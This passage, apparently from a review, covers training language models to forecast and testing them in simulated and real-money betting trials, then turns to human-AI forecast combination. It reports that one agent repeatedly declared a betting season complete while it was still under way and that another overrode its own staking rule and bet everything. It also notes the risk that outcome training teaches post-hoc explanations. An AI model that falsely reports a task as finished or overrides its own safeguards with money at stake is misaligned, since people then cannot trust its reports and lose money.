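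Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, with news headlines from before each forecast date. The model saw each question only once, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

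Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, made the model severely overconfident despite the proper scoring rule. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model gives two answers, 90% and 100%. The 100% answer scores 0.01 higher than the other if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.01 lower. But with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 or −1. The 100% answer then gets +1 nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards it.

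With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The share fell to 7.9% when Turtel and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, but some answers then mixed Chinese with English or contained gibberish. They added penalties for such text and also tried ReMax, another method without this division.

The table shows their main results and those of a 2026 successor. ECE depends on how each study forms its bins, so the figures are comparable only within each set of questions.

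| Questions | Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | DeepSeek 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | Trained with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 965 from news events | GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
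| | Trained on the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| | Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| | Trained on a score focused near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

In the 2025 test, training made a small model more accurate than o1, which was probably much larger, but the market was still much more accurate than either. The market's expected calibration error (ECE) was close to the minimum the test could measure, because with 1,265 questions in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of similar accuracy would have an ECE of nearly 0.03 by chance.

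*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the earlier study, compared five proper scoring rules as training rewards. It used the same model, settings and 7,076 training questions for each rule, and left out the division that had caused overconfidence. All five rules improved the Brier score. The log score gave the best calibration, but the main comparison trained only one model per rule, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

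The rule that focuses on probabilities near 50% barely improved calibration. It gives almost the same reward to forecasts of 10% and 20%, so it does little to push a model toward the more accurate one. This may have mattered because only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so many forecasts needed to be low.

Recalibration might have achieved much of the gain from training. Moving every forecast in a bin by the bin's average error improves the bin's Brier score by the square of that error. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.110, so this would have improved its Brier score by at least 0.012, more than half of the 0.021 gained by training on the log score. But training also improved the ranking of the forecasts, which Platt scaling cannot do. The AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.741 with the log score and to 0.751 with the Brier score.

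*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to both trained and untrained models. The Brier scores of the four untrained models improved by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of the three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. Recalibration removed most of the untrained models' disadvantage, but the best trained model still scored 0.171 afterward, compared with 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, which was untrained.

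### Rewarding answers and confidence together

Many questions are open-ended, such as who will win an election, so the model has to choose an answer as well as a probability. Ordinary training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that this reward does not discourage guessing and often makes calibration worse. They have the model state its confidence, and they subtract a Brier penalty from the reward.

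If an answer has a chance c of being correct and the model states c as its confidence, the expected reward is

c − c(1 − c) = c²

This increases with c, so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly. With the log score instead, the model would sometimes do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. An answer with a 20% chance of being correct would earn −0.30 on average, while a certainly wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

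Damani and colleagues report that their reward substantially improved calibration while maintaining accuracy, including on kinds of questions not in the training data. It also did better than separate programs trained to assign confidence to finished answers. They tested it on question-answering tasks, not on forecasts of future events.

A Max Planck group trained OpenForecaster, a small model, with a similar combined reward on tens of thousands of forecasting questions generated from news. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) say that work of this kind has not been tested yet with real money or in tournaments against experts. They also warn that training on outcomes may teach a model to write explanations that fit what happened rather than the evidence available at the time.

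*Future-as-Label* (2026) tries to prevent leaks by giving the model only information from before the forecast date and having a separate system determine the outcome. According to Metaculus, Foresight-32B, a model trained this way, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions not used in its training, compared with 0.211 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. In another backtest, GPT-OSS-120B performed about as well as Gemini 3 Pro after the forecasting company Mantic trained it. As of May 2026, Metaculus knew of no such model that had outperformed the best commercial ones.

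Most of this training also doesn't teach models to do research. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the 2025 model from Turtel and colleagues worked from information collected in advance, so it never learned what to search for. FutureWorld instead lets a model search for evidence on questions that are still open and rewards it once they resolve. This prevents outcomes from leaking into training, but the model can't learn from a question until it resolves.

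## Betting trials: simulated seasons and real-money accounts

Most of the studies so far score an AI system's forecasts. A betting trial also tests which bets the system picks and how much it stakes, and measures the result in money. Researchers have run such trials on a past football season, a live tournament and recorded market prices, and with a few real-money accounts.

### A football season, one matchday at a time

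In *KellyBench*, published in April 2026, AI agents bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. On each of 120 matchdays, an agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, places at least one bet, and then receives the results and player statistics. It starts with thirty years of past results and can write and run its own statistical models, but it has no internet access. Its task is to grow its bankroll as fast as possible over the long run. The odds include a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor without an edge loses about 5% of each stake on average.

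Five models each played the season five times. Every model lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bets per run | Log score minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | +0.054 |
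| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | +0.080 |

The last column covers only the bets the agents placed, on which all five models were less accurate than the odds. By the growth identity, a deficit of 0.016 would cost a full Kelly bettor roughly 1.6% of the bankroll per bet even without the margin, or about 84% over 115 bets. GPT-5.4 lost only 8% because it staked far less than full Kelly.

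The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.209). When Grady and colleagues resampled Claude's daily results, about a third of the simulated seasons were profitable. All 25 runs covered the same matches, so one unusual season could have affected every model.

The models' training data extended past the end of the season, so it may have included the results. The instructions therefore told agents to follow a fixed set of rules rather than their memory. Before one match, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but it still followed its statistical model. Leaked results would normally raise profits, so they cannot explain the losses.

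Newly promoted teams were particularly hard to forecast because they had little or no recent record in the league. In the opening match, the promoted team Burnley played Manchester City, the champions. Claude's statistical model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds of 8.00 implied 12.5%. Claude staked 12.7% of its bankroll on a Burnley win, a draw and fewer than 2.5 goals, and lost all three bets. The largest stake was on a Burnley win, where the forecast was furthest from the odds. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams, and in 22 it consistently misjudged draws or outsiders.

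### Staking plans and actual stakes

The Kelly stake appeared in nearly every model's reasoning, but many models did not use it. In nine runs the agent had no systematic way of sizing its bets, and in seven it wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake but never ran it when betting.

The most expensive error came in a Kimi K2.5 run. The agent had written a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but it kept sending malformed commands and never used the function. It then bet 98% of its remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton through one garbled command, and the run ended in bankruptcy. In another Kimi run, the agent declared the season complete 39 times while it was still under way, as its bankroll fell from £220 to £40.

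Other errors were less dramatic. GPT-5.4 wrote at length about Kelly staking but bet fixed percentages of its bankroll. In its most profitable run, Gemini calculated every stake as if its bankroll were always £200, so its winnings did not compound.

Some runs responded well to evidence. One GPT-5.4 agent found that its model had a log score of 0.974 against the market's 0.971, concluded that it had no edge, and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays. By contrast, a GLM-5 agent noted that home teams it had given a 40% chance of winning won only about 30% of the time, but never corrected its model.

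Runs that kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, and those that never adapted lost 70.0%. Stronger models adapted more often, so the difference does not show how much adapting helped.

Grady and colleagues also tested people to find out whether anyone could profit from the same data. A specialist with two years' experience of football models made 5.1% on 39 bets, and an AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. The specialist's result is weak evidence that the data could yield a profit, since their own model implied a 38% chance of losing money over those bets. A standard statistical method from the 1990s lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five AI models.

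Access to the checklist that betting experts had written for grading strategies may have reduced Claude's losses. With it, Claude lost an average of 0.7% over three runs. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers did not improve its results.

### The 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four agents to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before each kick-off, so the results could not leak into the forecasts. The agents searched the web, gave probabilities for a win by either side or a draw after 90 minutes, and could stake up to $100 of virtual money on each match.

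The four agents were Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. They agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Their Brier scores, summed over the three outcomes, ranged from 0.471 to 0.483, slightly worse than the market's 0.469. The correlations between their probabilities and the market's ranged from 0.97 to 0.99.

All four agents were underconfident about their top picks. Their ECE was 0.068 for Gemini, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for ChatGPT and 0.116 for Claude. These figures cannot rank the agents reliably, because with 104 matches spread over six or seven bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance.

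There is better evidence that the error was underconfidence. ChatGPT's top picks were right 68% of the time, and its ECE implies an average confidence of about 57% if its forecasts were too low in every bin. The market also underrated favourites. Those priced at around 48% won 62% of the time, and those at around 62% won 78%. This may only mean that the tournament had unusually few upsets. The agents' forecasts were also so similar to the market's that they hardly count as separate evidence.

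The betting results differed much more than the forecasts.

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return per dollar | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | 0% |

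Agents with the same top pick can make opposite bets. Suppose the odds imply a 60% chance that the favourite wins, and one agent estimates 61% while another estimates 57%. Ignoring the bookmaker's margin, there is value in the favourite by the first estimate, and in the draw or the underdog by the second. When forecasts are this close to the odds, a difference of a few percentage points decides the bet, and much of that difference may be error.

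Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but placed most of its bets against the favourite, looking for better value. It tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok nearly always backed the favourite and staked more when it was more confident. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini lost money on their bets against the favourite. Grok made 33% on such bets but placed only five.

Stake size explains most of the remaining difference in dollars. The rule of backing every favourite earned more than any agent because it staked more, but its return per dollar was about the same as Grok's. Gemini staked an average of $84 per bet and Claude $21.

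Luck could account for much of the difference between the agents' returns. With equal stakes, chance would typically move Grok's return by about seven percentage points and Claude's by about 14, so neither result is clearly different from breaking even. A tournament with more upsets might have reversed the ranking. The bets on knockout matches also used opening odds, which may have changed by the time the agents made their forecasts.

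### A week of Polymarket prices

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models on far more bets. It recorded news and outstanding buy and sell offers for thousands of Polymarket contracts between 6 and 12 February 2026. Each model made about 5,100 predictions, and a simulation then bought contracts from the recorded offers. The table shows results for stakes of $10 multiplied by the model's confidence.

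| Model | Correct bets | Average confidence | Return | Sharpe ratio per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 85.9% | +17.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 85.5% | +6.2% | 0.01 |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 87.1% | −9.2% | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 83.8% | −11.4% | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 86.2% | −12.1% | −0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 83.6% | −17.8% | −0.22 |
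| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 80.8% | −25.2% | −0.22 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of bets gives the number of standard errors between the average return and zero. The result is about 1.4 for MiMo (0.02 × √5,100) and about 0.7 for Gemini, so either profit could be luck. The true figures are probably lower, because many contracts concerned the same event. The average returns of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are more than 12 standard errors below zero.

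All seven models look overconfident, partly because of the test's rules. A model could bet only if it stated a confidence above 60%, even though a bet can be worth making at a much lower probability. A 20-cent contract, for example, is worth buying if it has a 30% chance of paying out. A model's stated confidence may therefore reflect how attractive the bet was as well as the model's estimate of how likely the outcome was.

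The simulated profits also depended on small stakes. As the base stake approached $1,000, the cheapest offers ran out and returns for both profitable models fell sharply.

### Slot machines and loss-chasing

Gamblers who chase losses raise their stakes to win back what they have lost. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, looked for loss chasing in six older or smaller models playing a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average and the Kelly stake was zero. Every game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money.

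When each bet had to be $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72%. After a loss, the stake as a share of the remaining money rose by an average of 58% when the model chose the stake and 10% when it was fixed. The smaller rise is automatic, because $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance. Both averages count any fall in the share as zero, which inflates them.

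A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, suggests that choosing a new stake after each result makes bankruptcy more likely. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it picked one stake and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could change the stake every round. Some of the difference comes from playing a losing game for longer rather than from loss-chasing. The model played about 16 rounds when it could change its stake, but usually stopped after its first loss when it could not.

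In a second game, prompting models to set their own profit target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and the models often raised the target as they played. Telling models to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies that came with letting them choose their stakes.

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Out of a possible 50 rounds, the rich character played 1.1 on average and the poor one 37.4. Dubedy links this to prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they face losses. But the prompt told the rich character to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take calculated risks, which could explain most of the difference.

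The model's risk estimates hardly changed as it saw more results. It gave a fairness rating of 60 out of 100 to a machine that paid out half the time, and 54 to one that paid out 35% of the time.

Slot machines involve no skill, so these experiments are weak evidence of how a current agent would bet when it might have an edge. In the KellyBench runs, after a series of losses, one Claude agent cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount, while a Kimi agent overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its last bet.

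### Six accounts with $10,000 each

Simulations can miss costs that real traders pay. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, take notes and trade in 29 series of markets, with no more than 15% of its account in any one market. The rules did not allow people to override individual trades.

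All six accounts lost money, for a combined loss of $14,368 out of $60,000, or 24%. GLM-4.7 lost the least, at 16.0%, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost the most, at 30.8%. GPT-5.2 lost 20.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9%.

Trading costs probably explain part of this. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, and the models made 2,916 trades in eight weeks. An agent that bought at 50 cents and immediately sold at 48 would lose 4%. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear link between how much a model researched and how well it did, though six models are too few to rule one out.

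The same models lost only 1.1% on average in real-money accounts on Polymarket between 9 February and 9 March. There they could search the whole exchange for markets, but they traded much less, and one did not trade at all. Keeping most of an account in cash limits its losses, so the smaller losses do not show that the agents chose better bets.

A few good weeks can be misleading. The account for an early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, 25 days after the start, but by 9 March it was down 20.0%.

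### Staking rules and the Kalshi pilot

The bettors in *Prediction Arena* chose their own stakes, so their losses may reflect badly sized bets as well as poor forecasts. In a small replay of past markets, *Beyond Forecasting* kept the forecasts fixed and found that better bet selection, bet sizing and risk limits improved the results.

Gu and colleagues made a much larger comparison in July 2026, applying several staking rules to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than those in the other trials. The table shows returns per dollar staked for five of the stronger forecasters, with letters marking different prompts. Proper betting, described earlier, sizes each position by the gap between forecast and price.

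| Forecaster | Proper betting | Simplified Kelly | Mostly on largest gaps | Mostly on smallest gaps | Full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +38.9% | +14.6% | +8.6% | −0.3% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0% | +12.2% | +2.2% | −4.6% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7% | +11.0% | +4.3% | −1.8% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | +16.8% | +8.2% | +3.8% | −1.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | +7.3% | +5.3% | −1.5% | +0.3% | −100% |

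Full Kelly, which is very sensitive to miscalibrated probabilities, wiped out four of the five bankrolls. It multiplied the fifth more than twelvefold, but with a very large margin of error. Gu and colleagues describe proper betting as the only rule that reliably turned accuracy into profit, although the simplified Kelly rule also made money for all five forecasters here.

The first three forecasters had better Brier scores than the market. The two versions of GPT-5.5 had worse scores than the market but still made a profit, which is possible under the profit decomposition. Version B's worse score subtracted 15.4 percentage points from its return, and its divergence from the market added 32.2.

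These returns are much better than those in the other trials, but they come from a simulation that assumed orders of any size would leave prices unchanged. Most of the 18 models lost money. Chance is unlikely to explain the returns of the best three, even after allowing for selection, because their 95% intervals for proper betting all start above 14%. It is unclear how much of the return would remain if larger orders moved the price against the bettor.

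Gu and colleagues also tried betting with real money. A Gemini 3 agent started with $200 on Kalshi and traded for 26 days in April and May 2026. It made 1,605 forecasts and completed 236 orders in 129 markets. It ended with $360.67, a return of 80.3% after $26.31 in fees. The pilot shows that an agent can carry out the strategy on a real exchange at this scale.

The 26-day trial is much weaker evidence that the strategy is profitable. The return was 80.3%, but it falls to 24.2% without the three best and three worst trades. About 72 percentage points of the full return came from having a better score than the market, and only eight came from divergence. In the archived forecasts, the score gap always accounted for less than half of the profit. Over 26 days, luck may explain much of a gap this large.

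The published margin of error also looks too narrow. Gu and colleagues give an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12. That ratio is equivalent to 0.175 per day, which puts the average daily return only 0.9 standard errors above zero after 26 days. The usual approximation gives an interval of about −2.8 to 9.5. (Kagan, who worked on the study, is at Kalshi's research arm. The paper warns readers not to treat the results as trading advice.)

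### Founders' reports of large gains

The largest reported profits come from companies that sell or develop AI forecasts. In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, relayed two such reports from a conference. The founder of Preseen said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. It also claimed to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both founders but gives no trading records.

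The Preseen figure is mathematically possible. It requires the money to double about 16 times, or once every two weeks. A Kelly bettor with a five-point edge on 50-cent contracts would grow their money by 0.5% per bet on average, so 16 doublings would take about 2,200 bets, or ten a day. An automated system could place that many, but each bet would have to settle before its winnings could be bet again.

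Luck alone is unlikely to turn $35 into $2 million in any single account. At fair prices, no betting strategy changes the expected size of a bankroll, so the chance is at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. But an exchange can have a great many small accounts, and people hear about the one that succeeded. The report also leaves out facts an investor would need, such as whether the company ran other accounts, added money later or took large losses along the way.

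Even if the figure is right, it does not predict future returns. When Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply its money by the same factor again, the founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and now had to compete with similar systems. PolyBench's simulated returns fell at larger stakes, which also suggests that the gain would be hard to repeat with a larger balance.

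### How many bets it takes to rule out luck

Grady and colleagues published every KellyBench run, and the results show how easily selective reporting could mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 66% on average and went bankrupt in three of five runs, but its best run made a 33.7% profit. If its developer had opened five accounts and announced only the best, the public would have heard only about the profit.

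Survivorship bias can produce this without any dishonesty. If 1,000 people with no edge each place 100 equal bets at even odds, about 28 of them will make at least 20 cents per dollar staked. Those 28 are the most likely to start a company or speak at a conference, while the others have little reason to publish their results.

A longer record reduces the role of luck, but the number of bets needed is large. Suppose a bettor buys one contract at a time, with an edge e and a true probability p of winning. To have an 80% chance of detecting the edge, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the bettor needs roughly

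n = (2.8/e)² × p(1 − p)

independent bets. People use "a 3% edge" to mean either a true probability three percentage points above the price or an average profit of 3 cents per dollar staked. The table gives the number of bets for both.

| Price of each contract | Edge of three percentage points | Profit of 3% per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 990 | 81,000 |
| 50 cents | 2,200 | 8,700 |
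| 90 cents | 570 | 730 |

The two meanings differ most for longshots. On a 10-cent contract, a three-point edge gives an average profit of 30% of the amount bet, while an average profit of 3% requires an edge of only 0.3 points.

These figures assume that the bets are independent and the edge stays the same. Related bets each add less information, so a trader with several contracts on one election needs more bets in total. The edge may also disappear before the record is long enough to confirm it, as other traders find the same pricing errors.

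Most of the trials were much too short to detect an edge of this size. Models averaged between 115 and 360 bets per KellyBench run, and no World Cup agent placed more than 104. With 104 bets at even odds, an edge would have to be about 13 points to be detected reliably. Confirming a three-point edge with one even-odds bet per match would take 21 World Cups or nearly six Premier League seasons.

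## Experiments in which people revise machine forecasts

In the betting trials, AI agents usually acted on their own forecasts. In other settings, a person often sees the machine's forecast and can override it by changing or replacing it. Alternatively, a fixed formula, such as an average, can combine the person's forecast with the machine's. To improve on the machine by replacing its forecasts, a person needs to know which ones are wrong, but an average can improve on it even if the person doesn't know this and is less accurate than the machine.

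### The averaging identity

The earlier formula for averaging a model's forecast with a market price also applies to averaging a person's forecast with a machine's. With equal weights, the Brier score of the average is the mean of the two Brier scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between the two forecasts.

Suppose the machine scores 0.12, the person scores 0.15 and the mean squared disagreement is 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical gap of 25 percentage points. The average of the two forecasts then scores 0.135 − 0.016 = 0.119, slightly better than the machine. An equally weighted average beats the machine only if the person's score is worse than the machine's by less than half the mean squared disagreement. In this example the difference is 0.030, just under the limit of 0.031.

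With less weight on the person, combining the forecasts can still help when the difference in scores is larger. Some small weight helps whenever that difference is less than the full mean squared disagreement. In this example, the best weight on the person is about 26%.

If the person replaces the machine's forecasts on a randomly chosen quarter of the questions and leaves the rest alone, the score moves a quarter of the way from the machine's score to the person's.

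| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.120 |
| Person alone | 0.150 |
| Equal average | 0.119 |
| Average with 25% weight on the person | 0.116 |
| Person replaces a random quarter of the forecasts | 0.128 |

The last two methods give the person the same overall influence, but only the average lets opposite errors cancel on each question. To match the 25% average by replacing a quarter of the forecasts, the person, who is worse than the machine by 0.030 overall, would have to choose questions on which they are better by 0.017. This requires the separate skill of knowing when the machine is wrong.

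However, averaging helps little if the person and the machine make the same mistakes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found them positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

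Byun and Wilder also analyse a person who does not know how closely the machine's forecasts track the truth, only that they have some minimum skill. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person can always gain by moving slightly towards whatever is new in the machine's forecast. If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is certain only if the machine is good enough or the person bad enough. For example, when noise makes up half the variance of the person's forecasts, the covariance of the errors must be less than half the minimum covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth. Even then, the person is guaranteed only to do better than they would alone, not to beat the machine.

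### Good and bad assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a November 2023 experiment in which 991 people had access to a chatbot while forecasting the values of six quantities at the end of December. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, which was given instructions based on superforecasters' methods. A second group used the same model, but it was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

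People's average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the poor one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The first two columns of figures in the table show how far each assistant's own forecast was from the truth. The last three show people's average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors after extreme values were capped.

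| Quantity | Good assistant's forecast | Poor assistant's forecast | Control group's error | Error with good assistant | Error with poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing power | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
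| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The poor assistant's forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions, but its users did better than the control group on five of them. Schoenegger et al. suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model may itself help. A simpler explanation is that few people know how many commercial flights operate worldwide, so even a figure 46% too high can help them avoid a wild guess. Xu et al. note that the experiment does not isolate the cause.

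The Bitcoin question had a large effect on the results, and some participants seem to have forecast the price of a bitcoin instead of the network's computing power. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.024). Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

With the same question left out, the error of the group's median forecast was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant made individual forecasts more accurate on average but nearly doubled the error of the median. Wild guesses in opposite directions have little effect on a median, but a bias that everyone picks up from the same assistant shifts it. With all six questions included, however, the poor assistant's group had the best median, so this result depends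 on leaving that question out.

Schoenegger and colleagues do not test whether the assisted people beat the model alone. They report the assistants' errors as percentages and people's errors in standard deviations, so readers cannot compare them directly. The experiment had no group without a chatbot. Participants gave single numbers as answers, so the results do not measure the calibration of people's probabilities.

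### Statistical models and a reversed experiment

Before language models could forecast, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which teams combined people with statistical models. Schoenegger and colleagues describe one of the competition's systems, SAGE, which Benjamin and colleagues reported on in 2023. SAGE pooled people's forecasts with machine forecasts, including some from ARIMA models, which predict a series of numbers from its past values. It was more accurate than its human-only baseline.

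Human Forest, another method from before language models, let forecasters define a group of similar past events and look up how often a given outcome had occurred. These forecasters beat statistical models. But a model that only extrapolates past numbers does not use news of a new law or a ceasefire, so people could easily add information it lacked. They have less to add to an AI system that searches the news.

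In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse case, in which machines revise their forecasts. GPT-4 and Claude 2 answered 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, saw the human crowd's median forecast and then answered again.

| Model | First Brier score | After seeing the human median | Simple average of model and human median |
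|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models became more accurate, and both revised their forecasts more when the human median was further from their first answer. But their revised forecasts were significantly less accurate than a simple average (p = 0.011 for GPT-4 and 0.001 for Claude 2). This result directly compares free revision with a fixed formula on event probabilities, but the models did the revising, so it may not apply to people.

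The comparison also leaves out the human crowd's own score, which may have been better than the average of the human and machine forecasts. The averaging identity implies that averaging with a model improved on the crowd only if the two typically disagreed by more than about 28 points for GPT-4, or 40 points for Claude 2. Neither gap seems likely to have been that large, so the people could probably have done better by ignoring both models.

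### The meta-analyses

Researchers have run many more experiments on other kinds of decisions, such as classifying images and spotting fake reviews. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances, measured in standard deviations.

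On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or the AI system did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was more accurate (g = −0.54).

In two tasks from one of the experiments, the AI system was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI system's help. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

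In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. The losses are therefore evidence about people using or overriding AI advice, and do not show that a fixed average of the two would also have lost. Showing the AI system's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not make a significant difference.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which produces text or images. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 results. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most studies never tested the AI system alone. People checked only small samples of the agents' work. Forecasting is at most a small part of this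 literature, so the losses may differ there.

In the 2026 analysis, dividing the task between people and AI was associated with better results. In forecasting, a person might check how a question will resolve while the machine works out the base rate. The association does not show that dividing the work caused the better results, because the studies that did so may also have differed in other ways.

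*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that people and AI systems did better together when people learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI system were associated with gains in joint performance when people also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. Forecasters often wait weeks or months for an outcome, so they are slow to learn when to trust a machine.

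### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists have found that people trust machines both too little and too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

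These findings are compatible, because the aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. That is a problem for probability forecasts, since even a perfectly calibrated machine is wrong on one in ten of its 90% forecasts. People who take each of these failures as a sign of a fault will gradually stop using a good machine.

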